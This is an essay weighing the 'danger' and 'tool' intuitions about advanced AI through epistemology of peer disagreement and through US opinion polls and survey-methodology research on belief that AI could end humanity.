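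People form intuitions from the cases they have met, so an intuition is more likely to be right about a new case that resembles the old ones in the ways that matter. A children's nurse deserves more trust about a feverish child than about a feverish horse. The tool intuition fits an AI that answers questions when someone types them. Gorillas and ants seem vulnerable to us because we outclass them, so the danger intuition fits a system that plans and acts better than any person. Since the extinction argument is about the more capable kind of system, this consideration favours the danger intuition. Defenders of the tool intuition answer that people will design and train this system. How much that helps depends on whether designers can reliably give a system the aims they intend.

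An intuition should also survive changes to details that ought not to matter. Aliens or a cleverer species of ape would still seem dangerous in the AI's place, but a brilliant surgeon would not, so the danger intuition needs the extra condition that the smarter party does not care about us. The tool intuition has exceptions too. An engineered virus is made by people and has no wants, yet it could kill millions if it escaped from a laboratory. Someone might reasonably reply that a virus that spreads by itself is not a tool, but then software that people made and that has no wants is a tool only if it also stays under their control. Each intuition therefore holds generally only with a condition that the other side disputes, so generality favours neither.

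Reflection should help because it exposes confusions and hasty comparisons. However, people can't judge how stable an intuition is by how certain they still feel, because, as Kelly points out in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, bad reasoning can feel exactly like good reasoning. A better test is whether people who learn more tend to shift their views in the same direction. Learning more can weaken either intuition, and philosophers can't work out which it weakens more without empirical evidence.

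A debunking explanation accounts for a belief in a way that would apply equally well if the belief were false. If people would fear clever machines whether or not the machines were dangerous, the fear has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's estimate of the danger. Andreessen gives such an explanation when he traces the fear to Prometheus and *Frankenstein*. His opponents can reply that people trust software because the programs they have used were harmless, which would be true even if a later program were lethal.

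Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, explains when it is fair to discount an opponent's belief because its cause is suspect. Parents tend to overrate their children, so I can discount a friend's certainty that her child is the best violinist in the school without relying on my own opinion of his playing. By the same rule, people can discount an AI investor's confidence that AI is safe, or the alarm of someone whose job depends on AI seeming dangerous. But a belief with a suspect cause may still be true, and this criterion could favour one of the two intuitions only if we had evidence about what causes them.

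An intuition cannot add support to a theory if people have it only because they already accept the theory. *Reflection and Disagreement* (Elga 2006) discusses a similar mistake, in which someone looks at red walls, notes that they look red, and concludes that their colour vision is reliable. People do something similar when they class software as a tool and then consult their intuitions about tools, or when they call a program a "being" and then find it threatening. The danger intuition is partly independent of the theory that people now use to defend it. Häggström quotes Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would at some stage take control, made about sixty years before Bostrom formulated the claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. But the tool intuition comes from everyday use of machines and needs no theory either, so the danger intuition has a slight advantage at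 most.

The last criterion is whether people who hold an intuition can explain why others get it wrong. If they can, their view accounts for more of what we observe, which counts in its favour. For example, astronomers who say that the Earth moves can also explain that it seems still because we move with it. People with the danger intuition can say that "software does what it is told" was a good rule for simple programs, but that their opponents apply it too widely. People with the tool intuition can say that we wrongly expect intelligent machines to have a drive for power because the two went together in the rivals our ancestors faced. Both explanations are plausible, and neither side can justify preferring its own by assuming that the other is wrong.

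### How far one criterion moves two people

Fit is the only criterion that clearly favours one side, and how much it should change someone's view depends on their starting credence. Suppose Dana gives odds of 19 to 1 that advanced AI could end humanity, a credence of 95%, and Tom gives odds of 1 to 19, or 5%. They agree that the danger intuition fits the case better, and that this better fit is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so each multiplies their odds by 3. The table gives the results for this piece of evidence, and for three or six independent pieces of the same strength.

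| Pieces of evidence | Dana's odds | Dana's credence | Tom's odds | Tom's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 to 1 | 95% | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 57 to 1 | 98% | 3 to 19 | 14% |
| Three | 513 to 1 | 99.8% | 27 to 19 | 59% |
| Six | 13,851 to 1 | 99.99% | 729 to 19 | 97% |

One modest criterion doesn't settle the dispute. It nearly triples Tom's credence, which may matter a good deal for what he supports, but he still thinks the claim is probably false. Dana's odds start at 361 times Tom's and stay there in every row, because both multiply their odds by the same number. Their credences eventually converge only because a credence cannot exceed 100%.

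Six independent criteria would be hard to find. For instance, fit and generality both depend on how much future AI will resemble past software. Tom might also dispute the ratio of 3. If he put it at 1.2, his credence would rise only to about 6%.

### Disagreement between equally informed people

Dana and Tom have not yet taken account of each other's opinion. In Kelly's (2006) sense of the term, two people are epistemic peers on a question if they know the same evidence and arguments and are equally intelligent, careful and honest. Christensen's main example is a restaurant bill. Two friends work out each diner's share in their heads, and one gets $43 while the other gets $45. They have been right equally often in past disagreements, and neither is especially tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks each should now give the two answers roughly equal credence.

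Elga defends this "equal weight view" by asking what would happen otherwise. Two friends who consider themselves equally good judges watch a long series of horse races. Whenever they disagree about the winner, one of them is 70% confident that he is right. After enough races he will be extremely confident that he is the better judge, although nobody has checked the results. Elga finds this absurd and concludes that the friend should not have favoured his own judgment.

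On the simplest version of this view, Dana at 98% and Tom at 14% would both move to 56%. But giving an opinion equal weight does not always mean averaging. Christensen, in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, imagines someone with a credence of 0.92 who learns that a peer has reached 0.91. That person should become more confident, because the peer's similar answer makes a mistake in their own reasoning less likely.

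Kelly objects that the equal weight view neglects the original evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a credence of 0.2, and one person judges it correctly while another arrives at 0.8. If both move to 0.5, it makes no difference that one of them had been right. Or suppose the evidence supports 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. Both would move to 0.8, and each would seem to have a good reason for a belief that the evidence never supported. Kelly's alternative, the Total Evidence View, counts both the original evidence and how peers responded to it.

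Kelly still thinks peers should influence each other. He describes a mathematician who finds a sound proof and shows it to her colleagues separately, and they all say it is unsound. She ought to become less confident even though she is right, because she cannot be certain that the mistake is theirs.

Christensen replies that moving towards a peer's opinion is the correct response to that piece of evidence, but doesn't make the resulting belief reasonable for someone who misread the rest of the evidence. That answers much of Kelly's objection, but the two still disagree about whether a person may use their own reasoning on a question to decide how much an opponent's opinion counts. Christensen thinks not, because a layman could then dismiss any number of experts for reaching the wrong answer.

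Some people prefer to treat both opinions as equally reasonable. Kelly allows this for small differences in credence. Christensen thinks it is hard to maintain when much depends on the answer, and imagines two doctors with the same evidence about a dying patient. One gives a 65% probability to a diagnosis that calls for an excruciating treatment, and the other gives it 35%. If the first doctor admits that 35% is just as reasonable, she can hardly order the treatment just because 65% is her own estimate.

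The AI debate is harder than the restaurant bill because people on both sides find the opposing view absurd. Elga considers a diner who works out a share of $28 and hears his friend say $280. The diner can trust his own answer if he would have expected beforehand to be right whenever a friend's answer struck him as insane. But if the friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of them has been right in half of their past disputes of that kind, the diner should think the two answers equally likely.

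Christensen's closest parallel to a clash of intuitions involves two people who can tell at a glance whether an eight-digit number is prime. They are equally accurate and very occasionally wrong. If one just "sees" that a number is prime and the other just "sees" that it isn't, each should become less confident, however vivid the experience. Christensen does let a diner stand firm against a friend who says that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The diner can do so because comparing a share with the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and the friend evidently hasn't made that comparison. "It's only a program" and "it would be smarter than us" may feel like checks of that kind, but neither has nearly as good a record of catching mistakes.

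These examples depend on track records, and nobody has one for predicting what machines smarter than humans will do. Elga thinks many real controversies also differ from arithmetic because they are tied to other disagreements. Ann and Beth, for example, disagree about abortion, but also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so Ann doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion. If Ann sets aside all the connected questions, she has no definite opinion about Beth's reliability. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a ‘peer disagreement’ mean?* agrees with Elga that nobody can judge impartially who counts as a peer.

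Disputes about AI can be tangled in the same way, so the equal weight view may not require Dana and Tom to adopt a view halfway between theirs. If they agree about most of the background and differ only over whether people can keep control, each should move a lot towards the other. On Kelly's view, whichever of them has assessed the evidence better can reasonably move less, but neither can tell who that is from how certain they feel.

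The equal weight view also has the awkward consequence that anyone who follows it has to become less confident of it when they learn that a peer rejects it (Weatherson 2013, *Disagreements, Philosophical and Otherwise*). *More hope for conciliationism* argues that some form of the view probably follows if evidence that we are fallible should change our beliefs, but that philosophers have not settled whether it should.

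The choice is easier for an onlooker who cannot assess the technical evidence. Kelly accepts that someone who knows only that two equally informed people have credences of 0.2 and 0.8 can sensibly adopt a credence of 0.5. Swoboda and colleagues point out that leading experts such as Hinton and LeCun disagree so much about the risk that at least one side must be fundamentally wrong. Someone who knows only that they disagree has no basis for siding confidently with either.

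### Whether a Moorean shift open to both sides is open to neither

A Moorean shift can succeed even when the other side can make one too. Moore required the speaker to know the starting premise, and two people cannot both know claims that contradict each other, so at most one of two shifts with contradictory premises can succeed. A critic might object that if each side can reverse the other's argument, neither is entitled to. But this would rule out every Moorean shift, including Moore's own, because anyone can reverse a valid argument on paper. The sceptic can reverse Moore's by starting from the claim that Moore cannot rule out that he is dreaming.

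The critic does have a narrower point. If we paired people who start from contradictory claims about AI, at most one person in each pair could be right, so at most half of all these people are. Someone who is 95% sure therefore needs a reason to think they are in the correct half, and feeling certain is not enough, because their opponent feels certain too. Nor can they say the opponent must be wrong because the opponent's conclusion is absurd, since Christensen's rule forbids that kind of dismissal. They need better evidence, or an intuition that does better on some criterion, and they should be no more confident than that evidence supports.

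Some of the conclusions people draw from opposed intuitions about AI are compatible. The sceptic concludes that extremely powerful AI will not destroy humanity, while the believer in danger concludes that a system is not safe merely because people built it and own it. Both would be right if people built dangerous systems and contained them.

### The argument from high stakes

Some people choose between the intuitions by comparing the consequences of being wrong. Needless precautions would waste time and money, while misplaced trust might lead to everyone's death. Müller and Cannon accept a mild version of this argument, that such a large risk is worth discussing even if its probability is very small. Swoboda and colleagues add that humanity would probably get only one chance to deal with a dangerous superintelligence. These are reasons to take precautions, but they are not evidence that AI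 is dangerous.

People with very different credences can still support the same policy when the stakes are high enough. Suppose a safety measure would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, and Dana and Tom treat their credences of 98% and 14% as estimates of that risk. Dana expects the measure to reduce the risk by nearly 10 percentage points, and Tom expects a reduction of 1.4 points. With eight billion people alive, even Tom's figure amounts to about 110 million lives saved on average. He can therefore support the measure while thinking that humanity will most likely survive without it.

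The usual reply is that tiny probabilities of vast losses can justify anything. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill 10³⁰ people by magic if you refuse. Even if you think the chance that he can do it is only one in 10²⁰, the expected loss is ten billion lives, so you should hand over the wallet if you decide by multiplying the probability by the loss. If you become more sceptical, he can threaten more people.

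This is a good reply to anyone who relies on the size of the loss, however small its probability. Someone whose credence in extinction was that small could ignore the argument from stakes for the same reason they keep their wallet, whatever that is. But Tom's credence was 5% before he considered any new evidence, and people take precautions against much smaller risks.

High stakes can also count against caution about AI. A permanent ban on advanced AI might leave humanity without a cure for some future plague, and someone who acts on every remote possibility of disaster has to count that one too. To compare such risks, people need to estimate how likely each one is without raising the estimate because the stakes are high.

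Some philosophers think that a person needs more evidence to know something when a mistake would be very harmful. If so, the stakes make it harder for anyone to claim to know that AI is safe, and therefore harder to justify the sceptic's Moorean shift, but the probability of disaster stays the same.

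## Opinion polls: how many people think AI could end humanity

The claim that people have hands is a Moorean fact partly because nearly everyone accepts it. Opinion polls can show whether nearly as many people share either intuition about AI. In five US polls between October 2025 and October 2026, the share of people who seemed to fear that AI could end humanity ranged from 27% to 73%.

The lowest figure comes from a poll by The Argument, a US magazine, in which 27% of registered voters said AI is likely to cause human extinction (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The highest comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which 73% of adults were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Three other polls fall in between. Yahoo and YouGov ran one (Android Central, *AI can do a lot of things, but is 'kill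 all humans'*), the research firm Public First ran another for Politico (The Express Tribune, 2026, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*), and ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran the third (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*). In a sixth poll, YouGov (2025) asked people to choose the most likely causes of extinction from a list. In the table, questions in quotation marks are in the pollster's exact words, and the others are paraphrased.

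| Poll and dates | Sample | Question | Result | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Which listed causes are "the most likely to cause human extinction" (choose up to three) | 16% chose robots or AI | YouGov |
| Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | How likely it is that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely | Android Central |
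| The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | How likely it is that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% likely | Jain |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | How great the risk is that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate | The Express Tribune |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | How concerned they are that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very, 35% somewhat concerned | Quinnipiac University |
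| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 adults | How great a risk of human extinction the growth of AI brings | 33% high risk | The Pulse of NH |

### Why the figures differ

Chance can't explain a range this wide, because samples of 1,000 to 3,000 people usually have a margin of error of only two to four percentage points. Much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked. Someone who gives AI a 10% chance of wiping out humanity would tell The Argument that extinction is unlikely. The same person might tell Politico that the risk is significant, since few people would board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing, and could tell Quinnipiac that they are very concerned. The same opinion would therefore count as worry in only two of the three polls.

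Quinnipiac's question is also the easiest to say yes to, because a person can be somewhat concerned that future systems *could potentially threaten* survival while expecting humanity to be fine. When pollsters asked how large the risk was, the answers were more alike than the headlines suggest. In Politico's poll, 37% chose one of the top two levels, and a month later 33% told ABC and its partners that the risk was high. Politico's 63% figure also includes people who called the risk moderate.

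The two questions about likelihood are harder to reconcile. The Yahoo poll found 53% and The Argument's found 27%. The higher figure is the earlier one, so growing alarm can't explain the gap. Some people may have read "destroy humanity" more loosely than extinction, to include a ruined society with survivors. The Argument also polled registered voters instead of all adults. Another possible cause is acquiescence, which means that some respondents tend to agree with a statement whatever it says. Yahoo's respondents rated five statements about the future of AI, some hopeful and some frightening, and between 53% and 64% called each one likely. Only an experiment that gives different wordings to randomly chosen groups could show how much each of these matters.

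The answers a poll offers have a large effect even on milder questions. In March 2026 Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults by telephone how concerned they were about AI, and 80% were very or somewhat concerned. About a week later YouGov (2026) gave people online a list of feelings about advances in AI and let them tick as many as they liked, and 47% ticked "concerned". In March, 55% also told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a poll that also let people say AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Only 39% said "more harm" in that poll, because 52% took the middle option.

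AI also looks less frightening when people compare it with other dangers. In YouGov's poll of August 2025, 55% named nuclear war among the most likely causes of extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% an asteroid, all ahead of AI at 16%. This is consistent with the higher figures elsewhere, because someone can worry about AI and worry more about three other things. In April 2023, when nearly half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes concerned more people.

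Some of the worry may not be about extinction. In September, 38% were very concerned about human survival, the same share that had told Quinnipiac in March that they were very concerned about AI in general. Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats Politico's 63% mainly as a measure of how much Americans dislike AI. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without naming AI, 41% were concerned. But people do rate some AI risks higher than others. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make their own decisions and 54% of greater inequality. Extinction came last, at 33%, so many people who fear AI do not expect it to kill everyone.

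The questions about risk and concern come closest to the danger intuition. Most Americans agree with something like it, but a quarter told Quinnipiac that they were not so concerned or not concerned at all, so it is far less widely accepted than Moore's examples. Fewer people predict extinction, and only in the Yahoo poll did a majority call it likely.

### Change over time

The September polls followed a run of public warnings. Current and former employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, had said that AI could kill everyone. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) points out that Public First collected its answers while the warnings were in the news. The polls in the table all used different questions, so comparing their results doesn't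 show whether the warnings changed public opinion.

YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. According to its *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), 46% of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned in April 2023. The figure was 43% that November, in a YouGov sample of 1,989, and 36% by the end of 2024, as MarketingProfs reported. YouGov then found that concern had risen between March 2025 and the middle of that year. Concern therefore fell for well over a year while AI systems were improving quickly, and had begun to rise again long before the warnings of September 2026.

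Questions about AI in general give the best comparison of opinion before and after those warnings. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share saying AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026, but was 53% in the September poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a survey that asked largely the same people the same questions twice. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country was 42% in February and March and 39% in June and July, a difference small enough to be chance. Americans therefore seem to have become more negative about AI mostly between 2025 and early 2026.

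Fear of extinction could still have jumped in September while the general mood stayed the same. Older polls give a little reason to doubt this, because the two have tended to move together. Gallup's "more harm than good" figure fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, and YouGov's extinction figure fell over much the same period. Gallup's figure later rose again. But this pattern comes from only a handful of polls, and none of the earlier changes followed warnings as prominent as these.

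Polls that ask different questions can make it look as if the parties have changed their minds. In August 2025, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to name AI as a cause of extinction (18% to 12%). In the ABC poll of October 2026, Democrats were more likely to see a high risk (40% to 24%). This apparent reversal followed President Trump's dismissal of the warnings, but the first poll let people name only three causes, and 56% of Democrats used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The Politico poll, which had no such limit, found a smaller gap in the same direction as ABC's, with 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters seeing at least a moderate risk.

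### The tool intuition in the same polls

Quinnipiac asked in September which worried people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Of those polled, 52% chose humans using AI and 33% chose autonomous agents. The 52% may not be a majority for the tool intuition, because someone who is terrified of autonomous agents would still choose humans using AI if misuse frightened them slightly more. Many people seem to fear both, since CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports from a poll the same month that most Americans worry AI models will act on their own to harm people.

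*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that came closer to asking about the tool intuition directly. In October 2025, it asked 2,519 adults whether generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". About 42% agreed, 33% disagreed and 25% did neither. The survey had just described generative AI to respondents as "a tool", which may have encouraged agreement, although it had also described AI in general as sometimes working without human supervision. About 65% agreed that generative AI should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions, which fits poorly with seeing it as a tool, unless people had its makers in mind. The statement was also about today's systems, so a person could agree with it and expect later ones to be different.

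In the Yahoo poll, 61% thought it likely that AI will keep improving but never surpass human intelligence, and 64% thought it likely that AI will be able to perform any intellectual task a human can. These figures add up to 125%, so at least a quarter of respondents must have called both likely. Both could come true if AI matched people at everything and stopped there, or if "intelligence" includes more than performing tasks, but probably few respondents had worked this out. Gallup's results suggest a simpler reason for the 61%. Americans still rate AI as worse than people at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026.

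The same arithmetic applies to the 53% who thought AI likely to destroy humanity. At least 14% of all respondents said both that this was likely and that AI would likely never surpass human intelligence, so the danger intuition probably isn't what worries them. Jerry Hildenbrand, who wrote the Android Central column, is an example. He insists that machinery is not intelligent and that programmers do all the thinking, yet says he would have answered mostly as the majority did, because he expects people to wreck things with AI. A pollster would count him as fearing extinction, though he holds most of the tool intuition.

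### Belief and political priority

Few people who expect AI to end humanity treat it as an urgent political issue. In The Argument's poll, more than nine in ten of the voters who thought extinction likely left AI out of their top two issues. They made up a quarter of all voters. Only 6% of voters put AI in their top two, and only about 2% both did so and thought extinction likely. Most of the people who ranked AI highly must therefore have had some other reason, perhaps jobs.

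People's other fears about AI also tend to be about more immediate harms. Gazzetta's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports on Chapman University's April 2026 survey of the fears of 1,221 American adults. Two fears about AI made the top ten: that it will harm the political process (52%) and that it will harm the economy (50%).

One explanation is that the belief in extinction is shallow. A commenter in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* argues that people polled about an idea they know nothing about will give answers that are easily swayed and don't affect how they vote. Survey researchers use the term "nonattitude" for an answer that someone with no settled opinion makes up on the spot. The large effects of wording fit this explanation, and in YouGov's August 2025 poll a third of Americans said they understood little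 or nothing of what AI is.

However, people who say they know a great deal about AI are more worried than others. In the 2024 YouGov poll that MarketingProfs covered, 49% of them were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Quinnipiac asked about concern over AI in general in March 2026, and half of those who said they knew a great deal were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. People may well have exaggerated their own knowledge, but those who claimed a great deal had at least thought about AI before. Opinions on AI are also fairly stable. When Annenberg asked its respondents again after four months what effect AI would have on the country, the correlation between their two answers was 0.64, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. Annenberg did not ask about extinction, which people have probably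 thought about less.

The other explanation is that people believe in the danger but think they can do nothing about it. A voter has little reason to rank an issue highly if no candidate seems able to deal with it. The Washington Times (2026) reports an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which respondents trusted neither party to handle AI adequately. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But distrust is not quite the same as helplessness, and most people can name something they would like done. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 48% of Politico's respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it. If people feel helpless, it is more likely because they doubt that anyone will act than because they can't think of a remedy.

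Jain and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs suggest that the danger stays theoretical for voters until it affects them personally. They expect opinion to move quickly in a crisis, and Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until it happened. Someone replied similarly to the commenter who thought the belief shallow, saying the public would become very concerned if AI became a prominent issue. Timing may also matter. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity in a hundred years can sensibly vote on the price of food. So can someone who expects it in ten years but thinks no election will change the outcome.

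For that reason, a low ranking doesn't prove that a belief is insincere, but it makes it harder to assume that the 27% are as certain of extinction as Moore was that he had hands. Some may be that certain and have given up hope. Others probably chose "likely" because it seemed better than the other answers, and then thought no more about it.

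## Survey experiments: how firm the answers are and how far they depend on wording

Someone as sure of their view on AI as Moore was that he had hands would give the same answer next year, however a pollster phrased the question. Researchers can test whether answers are that stable by interviewing the same people again, or by running a split-ballot experiment, in which randomly chosen groups receive different wordings or question orders. Few have done either on AI and extinction, so some of the best evidence comes from older work on other subjects.

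### Answers from people with no opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) analyzed the answers of Americans who had been asked the same policy questions in up to three interviews, about two years apart. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. If everyone had answered by tossing a coin, about 10 in 20 would have done so. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

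People who gradually change their minds would not produce this result. If they had, their answers in the second interview would have predicted the third better than their answers in the first did, and Converse found that the two were equally good guides. He concluded that a small part of the public has stable opinions and most of the rest answer at random. If s is the share with stable opinions, then

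s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.65, so s = 0.3.

On this account, 30% of the public have a real opinion on the typical question and the other 70% have a nonattitude. The account almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question about whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. It fitted the answers to the other questions less well, which Converse attributed to a few people who really had changed their minds.

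Random answers can badly distort a poll about a rare belief. Suppose 10% of people think AI will probably end humanity, 60% think it won't, and the other 30% pick an answer at random. Half of the guessers will pick "likely", so the poll will report 25%. Guessing also makes a nearly universal belief look more disputed than it is.

*Opinions on Fictitious Issues* (Bishop, Tuchfarber and Oldendick, 1986) showed that many people will give an opinion about something that doesn't exist. In the best-known case, Bishop and his colleagues made up a law, the Public Affairs Act of 1975, and asked Americans about it. HuffPost reports that 20% to 40% of people offered a view in a series of surveys about fictitious or very obscure laws. In one experiment, 24% gave an opinion on the act when interviewers didn't offer an easy way to decline, but only 4% did when they could say they hadn't thought much about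 it. Bishop and his colleagues largely blamed the pressure to answer.

HuffPost and YouGov repeated the question online in 2013, with "unsure" as an option, and 15% gave an opinion. They told another group that President Obama wanted to repeal the act, and 39% of Republicans disagreed with him, compared with 3% of Democrats. When they attributed the proposal to Republicans in Congress, 28% of Democrats disagreed, compared with 4% of Republicans. Some people evidently form their opinion as they read the question, based on which politician it mentions. This is a reason for caution about the party differences that pollsters found after President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI.

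AI is a real subject that most people have heard of, and on real subjects a "no opinion" option can have a different effect. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) describes a 1974 experiment that asked Americans whether their local courts treated criminals too harshly or not harshly enough. The share without an opinion rose from 7% to 29% when the question let people say they didn't have enough information. But among those who gave an opinion, 84% said "not harshly enough" with one version and 85% with the other. If people behave the same way on AI, an explicit "no opinion" option would shrink the worried and unworried groups by the same proportion.

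### Agreeing with whatever the statement says

Acquiescence is a worry with any question that asks people to agree with a statement. Schuman and Presser (1977), in *Question Wording as an Independent Variable in Survey Analysis*, compared such questions with ones that make people choose between alternatives. In one of their experiments, from 1974, half the respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that most men are better suited emotionally for politics than most women. The other half were asked whether men were better suited, women were, or both were equally suited. In the agree-or-disagree group, 47% said men were better suited, compared with 33% in the group that chose among the three options.

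Acquiescence may not account for the whole gap, because the choice also reminded people that they could consider men and women equal. But the gap was widest among people with less than twelve years of schooling, 57% to 33%, and many researchers have found that acquiescence is more common among the less educated. When Schuman and Scott looked at a repeat of the experiment in 1982, both figures had fallen by about nine points, to 38% and 24%. The wording had distorted the level of opinion but not the trend, so the fall and later rise in YouGov's figures for concern about AI ending humanity deserve more trust than any single percentage.

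Hill and Roberts (2023), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, tested 53 questions in six surveys in the United States and China. They gave some people a statement such as "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" and others its opposite. If nobody tended to agree regardless of what a statement said, the share who agreed with the statement would match the share who rejected its opposite, apart from chance. On most questions the two shares differed, and the largest overestimates of belief were 40 to 50 percentage points. The problem is worst for rare beliefs, because a larger part of the agreement comes from people who would have agreed with anything.

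Hill and Roberts correct for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, by averaging the results from a statement and its opposite. Suppose 45% agree that AI will probably destroy humanity, and 25% of a similar group disagree with the statement that it probably won't. If acquiescence is equally strong in both directions, the true figure is 35%, and the original statement inflated it by ten points. The same correction could lower estimates of how many people hold the tool intuition, since acquiescence may explain some of the 42% of Americans who agreed in October 2025 that generative AI can only do what humans tell it.

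### Mixed feelings instead of no opinion

Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, explain unstable answers more charitably. They think most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas come to mind first, so someone can change her answer and still mean what she says each time. For example, she might be afraid of losing control of machines but also remember a chatbot's silly mistakes. If she answers a pollster just after seeing a film about killer robots, her fear may come to mind first. After an hour with a useless customer-service program, she may say there is nothing to worry about.

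This explanation can produce Converse's figures without anyone guessing. Suppose half the public leans one way on a question and half leans the other, and everyone answers in line with their own leaning 77% of the time. The share who take the same side twice is then

0.77² + 0.23² ≈ 0.65,

or 13 in 20 again. The first interview would also predict the third as well as the second does, because each person's mixture of ideas stays the same. Even counting how many people give the same answer three times wouldn't help, since both explanations predict a little under half. So these figures fit a public in which 70% have no opinion, and they fit equally well a public in which everyone has a mild one.

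*Nonattitudes and American Public Opinion*, a 1974 reply to Converse, used the same interviews and rejected the idea that only 20% to 30% of Americans have true attitudes. It argued that people with a real attitude can still give varying answers. Converse had also found that people who brought up a subject without prompting gave much more stable answers about it. But that stability might come either from firm opinions or from having ideas about the subject that mostly point the same way.

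If people answer by sampling from mixed ideas, the way a question presents an issue should change their answers by bringing different ideas to mind. Zaller tested this on four issues in *Experimental Tests of the Question-Answering Model of the Mass Survey Response* (1990) and found the effect on two. He later accepted that his theory had overlooked some attitudes that are harder to shape.

How much polls can contribute to the AI debate depends on which explanation is right. A pollster can learn nothing about AI from a person who guesses. But a person who gives a worried answer three times out of four leans towards the danger intuition, and averaging her answers would reveal it. Her intuition is still much less firm than Moore's belief that he had hands, which he would have affirmed every time.

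### YouGov's tests of April 2023

The closest test on AI and extinction comes from two polls that YouGov ran in April 2023. In the first, YouGov asked 20,810 adults whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether they supported a pause in some AI development, then how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. The pause question mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity", which could have alarmed people. For a follow-up poll of 1,000 adult citizens, YouGov dropped the question about intelligence and moved the pause question to the end. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did, and asked only the rest how concerned they were.

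Concern was 46% in both polls, and the share who were very concerned went from 19% to 18%. YouGov changed several things at once and did not assign people to the two polls at random, so this was not a split-ballot experiment. The follow-up also asked about eight other ways humanity might end, which could have raised concern about AI while the other changes lowered it. But the changes together can't have had a large effect, so the alarming introduction probably doesn't explain why the original figure was so high.

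The other eight threats help to show what a figure of 46% means.

| Possible cause of human extinction | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% |
| World war | 66% |
| Pandemic | 53% |
| Climate change | 52% |
| AI | 46% |
| Act of God | 42% |
| Asteroid impact | 37% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% |
| Alien invasion | 25% |

A quarter of Americans say they are concerned that aliens will wipe out humanity, so some of the concern about AI is probably just as shallow. One respondent in ten was concerned about all nine threats. Even if none of them meant what they said about AI, 36% of respondents would still be concerned about it. This correction is rough, because people can answer carelessly about AI without ticking every threat, and a few people may sincerely fear aliens.

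Before naming any causes, YouGov had also asked about the end of the human race in general, and only 43% were concerned. So at least 23% of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but not about humanity ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking a specific event is more likely than a general one that includes it. But the fallacy is strictly about probability, and people can dread nuclear war for reasons other than extinction. It seems more certain that people report more concern once a named cause gives them something to picture.

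Concern is also not a reliable guide to what people expect. Among respondents, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. Perhaps some believers expect the end of the world and look forward to it. The two figures were close for AI, which 44% thought was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were concerned about.

Young people may worry more about AI partly because they worry more about extinction in general. Among adults under 30, 60% were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over. The gap was almost the same for the end of humanity from any cause, 62% to 29%. However, older people were just as concerned as younger people about nuclear weapons.

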